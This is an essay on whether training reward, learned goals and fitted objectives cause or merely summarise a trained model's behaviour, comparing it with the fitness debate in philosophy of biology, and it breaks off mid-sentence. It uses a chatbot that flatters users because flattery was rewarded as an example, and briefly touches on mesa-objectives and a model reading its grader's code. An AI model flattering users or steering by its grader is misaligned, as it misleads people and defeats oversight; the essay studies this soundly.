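# Do reward and objectives cause a trained AI model's behaviour, or only summarise it?

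## What it would mean for a reward or goal to cause behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Engineers use the method for robots and game-playing programs, and AI companies use it to turn a network that only continues text into a chatbot. For a chatbot, people compare possible answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide the first network's further training. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that developers usually do this last step with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more or less probable in proportion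 to the score that followed it.

Since scores shape the model, people cite them to explain its behaviour. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. One person says that training rewarded flattery, another that the chatbot wants approval, and a third that it behaves as if it were maximising approval. The first claim is about events that ended before the chatbot was released, the second is about something inside the network now, and the third is about a pattern that an observer found in its answers. People treat these claims as interchangeable in conversation, but some may give a cause of the flattery while others may only redescribe it.

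### How a reward changes a policy

Suppose a simulated robot starts each run somewhere in a room and has a minute to reach a charging pad. In every training run, the pad is the only blue thing in the room. A few lines of code, called the reward function, output 1 when the robot reaches the pad and 0 otherwise. The training program uses this number, the training reward, to update the model's parameters.

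The network, regarded as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, is the policy. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes it π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. For the robot an action is a turn of the wheels. For a chatbot, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the training program can treat a whole answer as one action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted, and the expected return is its average under the policy. A policy-gradient method tries to raise that average, and in its basic form it does so with one line of arithmetic:

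new parameters = old parameters + step size × (return − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

In symbols, this is θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to change the parameters θ to make the action just taken, a, more likely in situation s. If the return G beats the baseline b, often the average return of recent runs, the update makes the action more probable. If G falls short, the update makes it less probable. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. The step size α is a small positive number that keeps any single run from moving the parameters far.

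Suppose the robot stands at a fork with the pad to the left, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of going left to 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. The robot goes left, reaches the pad, and gets a return of 1. With a baseline of 0.5, a step size of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.5, θ rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises the probability of going left at the next visit to about 0.525. If the robot had gone right and missed the pad, the return minus the baseline would have been −0.5 and the gradient for going right −0.5, so θ would also have risen by 0.1.

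Lambert derives why such steps raise the expected return. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probability of its starting point, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each response from the surroundings. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain the parameters, so the others drop out of the gradient. The gradient is then the return times the log-probability gradients, averaged over runs. Nobody has to differentiate the reward function, because the update uses only the number it outputs. So two reward functions that give the same numbers on every training run, with the same starting parameters and the same random draws, produce the same robot, even if their code differs. In this room, rewarding the robot for being "on the pad" is therefore the same training as rewarding it for being "on something blue".

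### Three things called the objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished three senses of "objective" that had often been conflated. Their "base objective" is the criterion by which training selects among networks, and it lies outside the model. In reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return, so it belongs with the training reward. Gershman points out that the definition of such a signal doesn't depend on any feature of the agent, and one could use it to score any agent.

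A represented goal, by contrast, is an internal state of the model that encodes an outcome and helps to select the actions that lead to it. The "mesa-objective" of Hubinger and colleagues is a strict version, which requires the network itself to search through possible outputs or plans and rank them by an explicitly represented criterion. PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, comes close to a clear example, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses it as one. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses one learned model to predict where each would lead and another to estimate the total reward along the way, and refines its plan accordingly. If the learned reward estimate rests on robust representations of desirable outcomes, those representations count as goals. The estimate is separate from the reward code, since either could change without the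 other. A network with no separate planning part might do something similar implicitly, in its parameters and activations (the values it computes on the way from input to output). According to the same paper, it is an open question how far existing networks do this.

The fitted objective, which comes last in time, is a reward or utility function that an observer estimates from the model's behaviour after training. Hubinger and colleagues call their version the "behavioral objective" and define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behaviour to a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Almost anything has a fitted objective. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to what the bottle cap in fact does and 0 to anything else, but we learn nothing about the bottle cap from this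 function because it only restates the bottle cap's behaviour.

The senses can diverge even when training goes well. The same paper describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects. Either policy would have earned full reward in training.

### Setting a variable instead of watching it

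Finding out which of these objectives causes anything requires an account of causation. Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in somewhat different forms, suits experiments best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* introduces interventionism's central idea with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a falling reading and a storm, so anyone who sees the needle drop should expect a storm. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause one. In Pearl's notation, the probability of a storm given an observed low reading differs from its probability given do(low reading), where "do" means that something outside the system set the value.

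X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances at hand. For Woodward, an intervention must take full control of X, cutting off X's usual causes. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The other causes of Y, those not on the path through X, must keep their values. A drug trial without a placebo group does not meet these conditions, because handing out the pills may speed recovery through the patients' expectations even if the drug is inert.

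### Four changes to the charging robot

If the programmer edits the reward code before training so that it rewards reaching a grey mat in the corner instead of the pad, and trains again from the same starting parameters, different runs score above the baseline. The updates then move the parameters in a different direction, and the trained robot drives to the mat. By the interventionist test, the training reward is a cause of what the robot does. However, the reward code affects behaviour only through the scores it produces. Changing "the pad" to "anything blue" changes no score in this room, so the robot behaves the same way.

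Suppose instead that the programmer makes the mat edit the day after training has ended. The robot still drives to the pad, because it computes its actions from the camera image and the stored parameters. The programmer could even delete the reward code without changing what the robot does. The edit could still matter if training continues while the robot is in use, because the edited code would then affect new updates. It could also matter if the robot can read the file, or has other information about how its grader scores it. The edit can then reach the robot as an input and alter its behaviour by changing what it believes about the reward. Whether training on reward produces models that care about such information is disputed.

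Researchers can also edit the network's internal state without retraining it. They find a set of activations that encodes "blue" and, in the middle of a run, overwrite it with the values that normally encode "red". The robot passes the pad and heads for a red bucket, so this state is a cause of its route. This does not yet show that the state is a represented goal, because a network that simply turned the robot's wheels towards the matching colour would do the same. If the bucket stands behind a low wall, a robot with only the turning reflex pushes against the wall, whereas one that uses the state to choose among routes goes round it. Going round is much better evidence of a goal, though a researcher would want to test several obstacles before concluding that the robot has one.

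Edits of this kind are routine in research on neural networks. Buckner and Millière (2024), in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, review methods for finding and manipulating particular components of a network to learn its causal structure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who take explanation of a model's behaviour to be causal explanation in Woodward's sense, remark that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can list every multiplication. Researchers still lack a description in larger terms, such as "blue" or "goal", that correctly predicts the network's behaviour when someone intervenes on it.

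That leaves the observer, who has watched two hundred runs and written on a sheet of paper: "1 for being at something blue, 0 otherwise". She crosses out "blue" and writes "red". The robot goes to the blue pad as before, and only her predictions get worse. (Had a developer taken her function and trained a new robot on it, it would have had effects, but as that robot's training reward.)

### Screening off

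The reward code mattered before training and stopped mattering afterwards, and the reason lies in the order of the causal chain. The reward function determines the returns, the returns shape the parameters, and the parameters, together with the situation, fix the probabilities of the actions. An earlier cause is screened off when, once a later state is fixed, changing the earlier cause makes no further difference. For the finished robot in a situation s with parameters θ, and for any reward function R,

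P(action | s, θ, R) = P(action | s, θ).

Once training has fixed a model's parameters, the training reward has no further effect on its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues likewise write that, after training, a model's direct output no longer depends on the base objective, meaning the objective used to train it.

The reward can still be a cause of behaviour when the parameters screen it off, because screening off shows only that a cause is indirect. A gas leak causes an explosion by filling the room with gas, even though the leak makes no further difference once the concentration of gas is fixed. Screening off does mean that the history of rewards cannot explain any difference in behaviour between two robots with identical parameters. They behave alike in the same situations, even if one of them learned by copying demonstrations and never had a reward. The history can't always be recovered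 from the parameters either, since "pad" and "blue" left the same ones.

### Why it has the habit, and why it acted now

Much of the disagreement over whether reward explains behaviour comes from confusing two questions. One is why a robot drives towards blue things at all, and the other is why it turned left just now. The philosopher Fred Dretske called the answer to the first a structuring cause and the answer to the second a triggering cause. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines a triggering cause as one that comes before the effect and is regularly followed by it, and a structuring cause as what makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the reason moving the mouse has this effect. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) uses the example of a thermostat.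 A drop in temperature turns on the heater, but the way someone wired the thermostat years ago explains why it controls the heater and not the washing machine.

For the robot, the patch of blue in the camera image is the triggering cause of the left turn, and the training reward is one of the structuring causes. Which label applies depends on the effect being explained. Ludwig notes that a structuring cause is itself a triggering cause of the wiring it brings about. In the same way, each return in training triggered one small update.

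Dretske also used the distinction to argue that beliefs explain behaviour as structuring causes. On his account, learning recruits an internal state to produce a movement because of what the state indicates about the surroundings, and the state thereby comes to represent what it indicated. Ludwig thinks this larger theory fails. He argues that a person who had existed for only five minutes could still act for reasons, so explaining an action by the person's reasons cannot mean describing their learning history. The same belief also leads to very different behaviour depending on what else a person believes and wants, which a single reinforced link between a state and a movement does not capture. And if the state came to control the movement because of what it indicated during learning, it acquired its content only as a result, too late for that content to explain the link.

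These objections count against Dretske's theory of belief but don't affect the two questions. The example of the five-minute person makes it clearer that the questions are separate. A robot whose parameters had come together by accident could have a represented goal and a trigger for every turn, with no reward in its past. Citing a represented goal therefore makes a claim about the machine's present state, and evidence about training bears on that claim only indirectly.

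### What a summary is, and why it can predict

A summary is a short description from which one can recover a larger body of observations. For example, "It goes to blue things" can replace an observer's record of two hundred routes taken by a model. The summary doesn't cause those routes, but it may predict the next one very well, because the parameters that produced the recorded routes will also produce the next. A barometer forecasts storms for the same reason, since its reading and the storm have a common cause. The summary keeps predicting well as long as the parameters don't change and new situations resemble the old ones. Philosophers of biology have long disputed whether an organism's fitness is a cause of evolution or a summary of this kind.

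A summary's usefulness depends on which behaviours it rules out. The bottle cap's function fits perfectly but predicts nothing, because we can write it down only after seeing what the bottle cap does. "It goes to blue things" does predict behaviour in new situations. More than one objective usually fits the same behaviour, though, and "it goes to the pad" fits the same two hundred runs. A test with a green pad beside a blue bucket could prove either description wrong.

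A summary can also be a true description of a cause. If the robot contains a state that encodes "at something blue" and uses it to choose routes, then the observer's sentence, read as a claim about the inside of the robot, correctly describes a cause of its behaviour. The sentence's fit with the behaviour doesn't show that such a state exists, because a reflex could have produced every run she saw. Overwriting the supposed state and blocking the robot's path with a wall would be a much stronger test.

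## Whether fitness causes evolution or only summarises it

Biologists often say that a trait spreads because the organisms that have it are fitter. Suppose a plant species comes in two forms, one of which tolerates shade. If the shade-tolerant form is fitter in a forest, and its seeds grow into plants of the same form, a biologist will expect it to become more common there. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether the difference in fitness causes the trait to spread. Causalists hold that differences in fitness are among the causes of evolutionary change. Statisticalists hold that the fitness of a trait explains and predicts changes in a population without causing them.

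### The tautology problem

The slogan "survival of the fittest" looks empty if the fittest are just the organisms that survive. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* (Ramsey, 2026) states the worry as a short argument. According to the theory of natural selection, differences in fitness cause evolutionary outcomes. If an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it has, fitness is itself one of those outcomes, and an outcome can't cause itself. Suppose a wildebeest has three calves while her sister has none. On this definition, "she had more calves because she was fitter" means only that she had more calves because she had more calves. Philosophers usually attribute the objection to Karl Popper, though Pence notes in *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* that Popper eventually gave it up.

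Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered that fitness is a propensity, meaning an organism's disposition to survive and reproduce in its environment. The usual comparison is with a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, an animal can be very fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds. Since fitness is therefore not the same as the number of offspring, it can help to cause that number without circularity.

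Brandon measured the propensity by the expected number of offspring. In Ramsey's example, a wildebeest has a probability of 0.3 of having no offspring, 0.2 of having one, 0.3 of having two and 0.2 of having three. Her fitness is then

(0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4.

A wildebeest's expected 1.4 calves is an average of the numbers she could have, weighted by their probabilities. She can't actually have 1.4 calves, and the figure stays the same whether she goes on to have three or dies young.

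Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, thinks this answer was unnecessary, because the objection rests on a mistake about what evolutionary theory explains. The theory has to explain why a trait spreads, not why a particular animal lived or died. "The trait spread because the animals that had it left more offspring" is not a tautology, because it would be false if, for example, the offspring didn't inherit the trait. On this view, fitness can simply be a count of offspring. Either answer defeats the charge of tautology, but they identify different causes. For Brandon, Mills and Beatty, the cause is the disposition that the 1.4 measures, whereas for Otsuka it is whatever trait led to the extra offspring.

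### Selection as a force

Elliott Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) is the classic statement of the causalist view. On this view, as Pence describes it, natural selection is a causal process that acts on populations, and fitness describes its strength and direction. Sober compared the theory of evolution to Newton's mechanics. A population with no evolutionary force on it keeps its gene frequencies, just as a body with no force on it keeps its state of motion. Selection, mutation, migration and drift (changes in frequency due to chance) are treated as forces, like gravity and magnetism. They add up to a total, from which the equations of population genetics predict the population's change, much as Newton's second law gives a body's acceleration from the total force on it.

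This picture is attractive because it separates the traits that selection favours from those that merely come along with them. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping sounds, but only the pumping helps an animal survive, so a silent heart would have done just as well. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* pumping, but only selection *of* thumping. Every heart that pumped also thumped, so a record of which animals survived would not show which of the two traits selection favoured.

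Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, argued against the comparison with forces. Newton's forces act separately, so a physicist can add them and then work out the acceleration, or work out the acceleration from each force and add those. Drift doesn't work this way. If someone tosses a fair coin four times, two heads is a likelier result than four, but the same coin and the same way of tossing explain both, with no additional force needed to produce four heads. Likewise, a helpful trait may take over in one population and die out in another under the same conditions, and nothing need have pushed it out of the second.

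Matthen and Ariew reject the idea that individual deaths can be divided into those caused by selection and those caused by drift. They imagine two animals that are alike except that one has better eyesight. If the weak-sighted animal falls off a cliff, its death looks like selection, and if lightning kills the sharp-sighted one, that looks like drift. But they argue that evolutionary theory leaves out such single events in order to isolate what makes a difference to the probabilities.

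Their objection seriously weakens the idea that drift is a force, since drift has no constant direction and no size that can be added to those of other forces. It weakens the idea that selection is a cause much less, because many causes are not forces that add up. Otsuka therefore treats the question of whether something is a force as logically independent of whether it is a cause.

### What statisticalists claim

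Statisticalism began with that paper and with *The Trials of Life* (2002), in which Walsh, Lewens and Ariew argued that explanations by selection and drift appeal to the statistical structure of a population and not to the causes below that level. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen later set out the full position in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* (2017), partly because they thought critics had misunderstood it.

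Matthen and Ariew distinguish two meanings of "fitness". Individual fitness, which they call "vernacular" fitness, is the capacity of an organism, such as a dark moth, to survive and reproduce. Trait fitness is the expected growth rate of a type of trait, such as darkness in moths, compared with other types in the population. They compare trait fitness to the expected return on an investment, which doesn't make the investment grow because it is the growth itself, estimated and projected into the future.

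The position consists of two positive claims and one negative claim about the mathematical models of population genetics:

- The models cite statistical properties of types of trait.
- The models explain changes in how common those traits are.
- The models do not cite the causes of those changes.

Walsh and colleagues still accept that individual fitness is a causal propensity, and that selection in Darwin's original sense, in which some organisms outlive and outbreed others because of what they are like, is a causal process. They give the example of the moths around Birmingham, where dark forms spread because predators caught them less often than the typical form. They consider this a good explanation of what happened there. However, it applies only to those moths, and it doesn't show what their history has in common with the spread of dark grey squirrels in North America. The models show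 what the two cases share by leaving out details such as the predators.

This concession makes statisticalism much less strange than it can sound. Ramsey writes that for statisticalists it isn't true, in a causal sense, that albino animals are rare because of selection against albinism. But Walsh and colleagues could happily agree that predators spot albino animals more easily, and that the resulting deaths keep albinos rare. They would deny only that the low trait fitness of albinism is a further cause. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers also hope to dissolve the tautology problem by reading the theory as being about populations alone.)

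### The four commitments

Walsh and colleagues rest the position on four commitments, one of which is that natural selection is a higher-order effect, meaning that it follows from what happens to individuals without any cause of its own. They ask the reader to imagine two particles moving apart in a container so that their centre of mass stays still. When one particle bounces off the wall, the centre of mass starts to move at once. Its position is a mathematical function of the particles' positions, so it moves without being pushed or receiving a signal from them. In the same way, once it is settled which organisms were born and which died, it is also settled which traits became more common.

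They accept that some properties of a large group can be causes. Air pressure, for example, is the sum of the forces from many molecules, and it can burst a balloon. The difference, in their view, is that the molecules' motions cause the burst without logically entailing it, whereas a complete list of births and deaths does entail the new frequencies. This seems right, but it concerns only the step from births and deaths to frequencies. A causalist is usually more interested in the step before, from the animals' traits to the births and deaths.

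Another commitment is that trait fitness is primitive, so nobody can define it in terms of the causal properties of the individuals in a population. Walsh and colleagues point out that ten tosses of a fair coin and ten tosses of a biased coin may both give five heads. By analogy, they say, two populations might contain the same individual causes and still have different trait fitnesses, because each is a sample from a different range of possible populations. The analogy is weak because the two coins differ physically even when their results match, and that difference makes one of them biased.

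The models are also "substrate neutral", meaning they apply to anything whose types grow at different rates. The same equations can describe competing investment portfolios or camels. Otsuka reports an answer from Roberta Millstein and her co-authors, who observe that (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q² can describe either the parts of a square or the proportions of genotypes in a population. The algebra alone doesn't show what someone is using it to represent, so it can't show whether that thing is causal.

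The last commitment is that whether a change counts as selection or drift depends on the model used to describe it. Walsh and colleagues imagine ten organisms of type H and ten of type T, which breed once a year and then die. In a warm year each H has six offspring and each T has four, and in a cool year the reverse. Over eight years, six warm and two cool, H rises from half the population to 84 per cent. A biologist who looks only at those years will find that H averaged 5.5 offspring and T averaged 4.5, and will call this selection. But if warm and cool years are equally common in the long run, a biologist who models the long run will find the types equally fit and call H's rise drift, because it came from a chance excess of warm years. Both models are useful, and Walsh and colleagues argue that a real cause could not be present under one and absent under the other.

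The example shows that the answer to "selection or drift?" can depend on the period a biologist has in mind, but it doesn't show that the causes depend on that period. Under both descriptions, warmth gave H more offspring than T in each of the six warm years, and a colder climate would have produced a different population. The models differ in how they project the eight years forward, but what happened in those years is the same under both.

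### Two offspring, or one or three

The best-known argument against the propensity view goes back to work the biologist John Gillespie published in the 1970s. Brandon's measure uses only the average of the possible numbers of offspring, but Gillespie's results seemed to imply that their variance, or spread, also matters.

Philosophers usually illustrate this with two types, A and B. Every A has 2 offspring in every generation. The Bs all have 1 offspring in some generations and all have 3 in others, with equal probability. The expected number of offspring is 2 for both types. After ten generations, a line that starts from a single A grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A line that starts from a single B grows only to 3⁵ = 243 if the Bs have 3 offspring in five of those generations and 1 in the other five. Beatty and Susan Finsen, and later Brandon, concluded that variance lowers fitness. Brandon changed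 his formula to the expected number minus some function of the variance, but he didn't specify the function.

Ramsey replies that the comparison controls for the wrong mean. The arithmetic mean suits quantities that add, but these populations multiply, so the right average is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. The geometric mean of 1 and 3 is about 1.73, so B was always the slower-growing type. In general, if one type always multiplies by x and another alternates between x + y and x − y, then over two generations the steady type grows by a factor of x² and the variable type by x² − y², which is always less. A fair comparison would pair A with a type that has 1 or 4 offspring, since the geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2. Five good and five bad generations would then give 4⁵ = 1,024, the same as for A.

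Ramsey is right that B's slower growth is not mysterious, but the reply is incomplete. The average final number of Bs, taken over every possible sequence of good and bad generations, is also exactly 1,024. A few very lucky lines, which can reach 59,049, pull this average up. The figure of 243 is the median, and B finishes behind A in about 83 per cent of sequences. The type with 1 or 4 offspring would average about 9,500, so Ramsey's fair comparison gives the two types equal typical outcomes but very different averages. Whether variance "matters" depends on which mean one holds fixed, and holding the geometric mean fixed guarantees the conclusion that it doesn't.

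The example still shows that Brandon's original formula doesn't measure fitness correctly in such cases, because it gives both types a fitness of 2 although A usually wins. But the example doesn't show that fitness is not a cause. The geometric mean is calculated from the same chances of having 1 or 3 offspring that Brandon's formula uses, and whatever makes a generation good or bad for the Bs is a cause in the ordinary sense.

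It also matters that all the Bs do well or badly together. If each B had the same chances as before but its luck were independent of the others', good and bad results would nearly cancel out in a large population, and the Bs would roughly double every generation, like the As. This supports the statisticalists' longstanding point that one can't always get a type's growth rate by averaging the expected offspring of its members.

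### The argument from population size

When chance affects each organism's number of offspring independently, Gillespie's measure of fitness is the mean number of offspring minus the variance divided by n, the size of the population. For an organism equally likely to have 1 or 3 offspring, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so its fitness would be 1.9 in a population of ten and 1.999 in a population of a thousand. Ramsey remarks that this is like a vase becoming more or less fragile depending on how many other vases there are in the city. In 2009 André Ariew and Zachary Ernst drew the statisticalist conclusion that Gillespie's result is a counterexample to the view that fitness is an individual's propensity, because the size of a population is not a causal property of any individual in it.

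According to Ramsey, the formula describes a type's share of the population, and philosophers mistook it for a description of the type's growth. Suppose a population has one A, which has 2 offspring, and one B, which is equally likely to have 1 or 3. B will then make up either one-third or three-fifths of the next generation, an average of about 47 per cent. B's expected number of offspring is 2, the same as A's, but its expected share is below half because one fewer offspring lowers the share by more than one extra raises it. With a hundred of each type, B's expected share is about 49.97 per cent, so population size changes the expected share without changing the organisms.

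This reply defeats Ariew and Ernst's inference. Ramsey also accuses *Four Pillars* of sliding from a claim about a trait's frequency to a claim about its growth, and the paper does move between the two within a few paragraphs. But it defines trait fitness as a relative growth rate, and Ramsey agrees that relative fitness depends on n. The two sides accept the same mathematics here but disagree about which quantity should be called "fitness". That disagreement gives no reason to doubt that individual fitness is a cause.

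Otsuka makes a simpler reply, which doesn't depend on Gillespie's formula. A causalist only needs an organism's traits to be one cause of its fitness. Similarly, the price of Otsuka's car insurance depends on statistics about other drivers, but it also depends on his own driving, and he would pay less if he had fewer tickets.

In some species, an organism's chances do depend on how common its type is. Ramsey describes salamanders that come in several types. Birds learn to look for the type they meet most often, so they catch a disproportionate number of it. Being rare protects a salamander only because the birds are less likely to look for its type. A rare type that no predator hunted in this way would get no such benefit, even though each of its offspring would make a larger difference to its share of the population.

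### One population or ten

Walsh (2010), in *Not a sure thing*, built a different argument on Gillespie's model. He held that causes satisfy the Sure Thing Principle, which he took from Judea Pearl. Roughly, a cause that makes an outcome more likely in every part of a population must also make it more likely in the whole. Correlations, however, can reverse when the parts are pooled, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Walsh argued that trait fitness behaves like a correlation.

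Suppose again that the As always have 2 offspring, while the Bs have 2.05 on average with a variance of 1. By Gillespie's measure, a B has a fitness of 1.95 in a group of ten and 2.04 in a population of a hundred. If we describe a hundred organisms as ten groups, A is fitter in every group, but if we describe them as one population, B is fitter. Changing only the description seems to reverse the fitness difference that supposedly causes evolution.

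Otsuka and co-authors replied in *Why the Causal View of Fitness Survives* (2011) that Walsh had ignored what population size means in biology and had confused ordinary probability with probability under an intervention. Biologists can get the size of an evolving population wrong, because whether a hundred animals form one population or ten depends on facts about the animals, such as which of them breed with one another. Taking down the fences between ten groups would therefore be a real change. Otsuka's review adds Robert Northcott's point that a genuine cause may have opposite effects in different circumstances. Fertiliser, for instance, might help a plant in wet soil and harm it in dry soil. Together these replies seem decisive to me, and Walsh's test does not disqualify fitness as a cause.

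### Intervening on selection and drift

Other causalists argued from the effects of interventions. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber argued that population size is a cause of drift, because changing the size changes how strongly the population drifts. In the simple model Otsuka uses, the variance of the change in a trait's average is inversely proportional to the number of organisms, so halving the population doubles the variance. Larry Shapiro and Sober similarly argued that altering the variation in fitness alters how a population evolves.

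Shapiro and Sober took their method from August Weismann, who cut the tails off newborn mice and found that this made no difference to their offspring's tails. According to Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, the lesson they drew was that Weismann had tested whether one property affected one later outcome, and hadn't claimed that tails have no effects at all. Shapiro and Sober contrast this with a quick argument they find in Walsh's work, that selection causes nothing because individual births and deaths already do all the causing. The same reasoning would imply that air pressure can't burst a balloon. Testing Walsh's claim would require removing selection while keeping everything that makes it up, which is impossible.

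Matthen and Ariew answered in 2009 that the proposed interventions don't reveal a causal relation. If a bachelor marries, he stops being a bachelor, but only because of what the word means. They argued that selection is tied just as closely to heritable variation in advantageous traits, so that nobody can change selection while holding that variation fixed. They accepted, however, that differences in a trait such as camouflage often cause evolutionary change.

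Otsuka objects that they reach this result by defining selection as a kind of evolution, whereas Ronald Fisher opened his 1930 book on the subject with "Natural selection is not evolution." This is a good objection, because selection in the biologist's usual sense can happen without evolution. Birds may eat most of the pale moths in a wood, but if moths don't inherit their colour, the next generation will be no darker. Selection and evolution are therefore separate enough for one to cause the other. The comparison with bachelors works better for trait fitness. If trait fitness just is the expected growth of a type, nobody can raise the fitness and then check whether the expected growth went up too.

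### Causal assumptions in the equations

Ariew, Rice and Rohwer also argue that even if selection is a cause, the models of population genetics may explain evolution without citing it. They compare these models with Francis Galton's account of why the descendants of exceptionally tall people tend to move back towards average height. Galton derived the pattern from the statistics of the population, without tracing the causes of anyone's height.

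Some equations in evolutionary theory do leave causes out entirely. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in the average of a trait Z as

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) / W̄,

where W is each organism's number of offspring, W̄ is the average of W, and Cov(Z, W) measures how far Z and W vary together. Take two lizards, one with skin 1 millimetre thick and one offspring, the other with skin 3 millimetres thick and three offspring. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so average thickness should rise by 0.5. If the young have exactly their parent's skin, it does, from 2 to 2.5. This is pure algebra. Otsuka notes that it would hold equally well for a "population" made up of Americans whose names begin with T, the kangaroos of Queensland and his three goldfish. But one has to count the offspring before using the equation, and by then the change has already happened.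 Otsuka concludes that it describes evolution without predicting or explaining it.

Biologists predict evolution with other equations, such as the breeder's equation, which Otsuka derives from explicit causal assumptions. He assumes that genes affect a trait, the trait affects the number of offspring, and the offspring inherit the genes. He also assumes that environmental influences on the trait are independent of those on fitness, and that all the effects are linear. The predicted change in the trait is then proportional to β, the causal effect of the trait on the number of offspring. If someone changes the environment so that β becomes zero, selection on the trait stops.

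A correlation between a trait and the number of offspring is not enough to show that the trait causes reproductive success. Suppose the tallest plants in a field produce the most seed, but only because they grow in the richest soil, which makes plants both taller and more fertile. Someone counting seeds might expect height to spread, but the next generation will be no taller, because the extra height isn't genetic. Field biologists try to rule out such cases by experiment. In a 1982 study, Malte Andersson altered the length of male widowbirds' tails and found that longer tails improved the males' chances of mating.

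Otsuka admits that his derivation shows only that causal assumptions are enough to derive the equations, and leaves open whether someone could derive them without any. A statisticalist might also reply that a correct estimate of a type's growth rate would already account for the soil. That is true, but we can't get that estimate from a single season's seed counts, which would be the same whether the soil or the height was responsible. So the claim that the models explain without citing causes is plausible for a pattern already observed, but much less plausible for a prediction about new conditions.

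Causalists can also accept that fitness is a summary. Pence describes their view as one on which an organism's fitness sums up a vast number of its causally relevant properties. To raise the wildebeest's fitness above 1.4, someone would have to make her faster, cure her parasites or drive off the lions, and any of these would also change how many calves she is likely to have.

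## Where reward in training resembles fitness, and where it does not

Reinforcement learning and natural selection both make things more or less common according to how well they do. If a chatbot's flattering answers score well, flattery becomes more probable, much as dark moths become more common where birds overlook them. Philosophers of biology dispute whether fitness causes such changes or only summarises them. The same question can be asked about reward, but nobody seems to have applied the full dispute to reward functions. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx asks a related question about what reward corresponds to in people. It should be simple enough to serve as an innate signal for learning, yet also be what a person tries to achieve. The mapping below is a proposal, and some parts hold up better than others.

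### Returns as offspring

One can read a policy as a population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Bloembergen and colleagues (2015) with describing this "population-policy equivalence". If the charging robot turns left at a fork with probability 0.7, imagine a population in which 70 per cent of the organisms are of the type "left". Training changes the probability as selection changes the share, and the other parts line up like this:

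| In a population | In training |
|---|---|
| One organism | One action that the policy took |
| Its number of offspring | The return that followed |
| The share of a type | The probability of an action |
| Trait fitness | The expected return of an action, or of a whole policy where several compete |
| The population's mean fitness | The expected return of the mixture |

Suppose a policy faces a single situation with three possible actions, and each run lasts one step, so that the return is just the reward. The actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0. The mean reward is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 0) = 1.1. For each action, multiply its probability by the difference between its reward and the mean:

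| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward − mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.22 |

If these were three types of organism, the products would be the rates at which their shares of the population change. This rule is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compare with the policy gradient in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Types spread if they do better than average and decline if they do worse, and the changes in their shares add up to zero.

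The ordinary policy gradient produces the same three numbers, −0.05, 0.27 and −0.22, but as changes in logits. A network that chooses from a list of actions usually outputs a number for each action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The rate at which an action's probability changes is found by subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change, 0.012, from the action's own logit change, then multiplying the result by the action's probability. This gives rates of about −0.031, 0.077 and −0.046, so the ordinary gradient in effect multiplies by each action's probability twice.

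This makes a large difference to rare actions. Suppose a fourth action also has a reward of 2 but a probability of only 0.005, taken from action 2's share. Under the replicator equation, it grows at the same relative rate as action 2. Under the ordinary gradient, its logit rises by only 0.0045, which is less than the new weighted average of about 0.009, so at first it becomes even rarer despite having the joint highest reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model that mixes several fixed policies. If two policies both earn the highest reward, the ratio between them shifts further towards the one that starts out more common, whereas the replicator equation would keep it constant. The reward doesn't explain which policy gains on the other, since it is the same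 for both.

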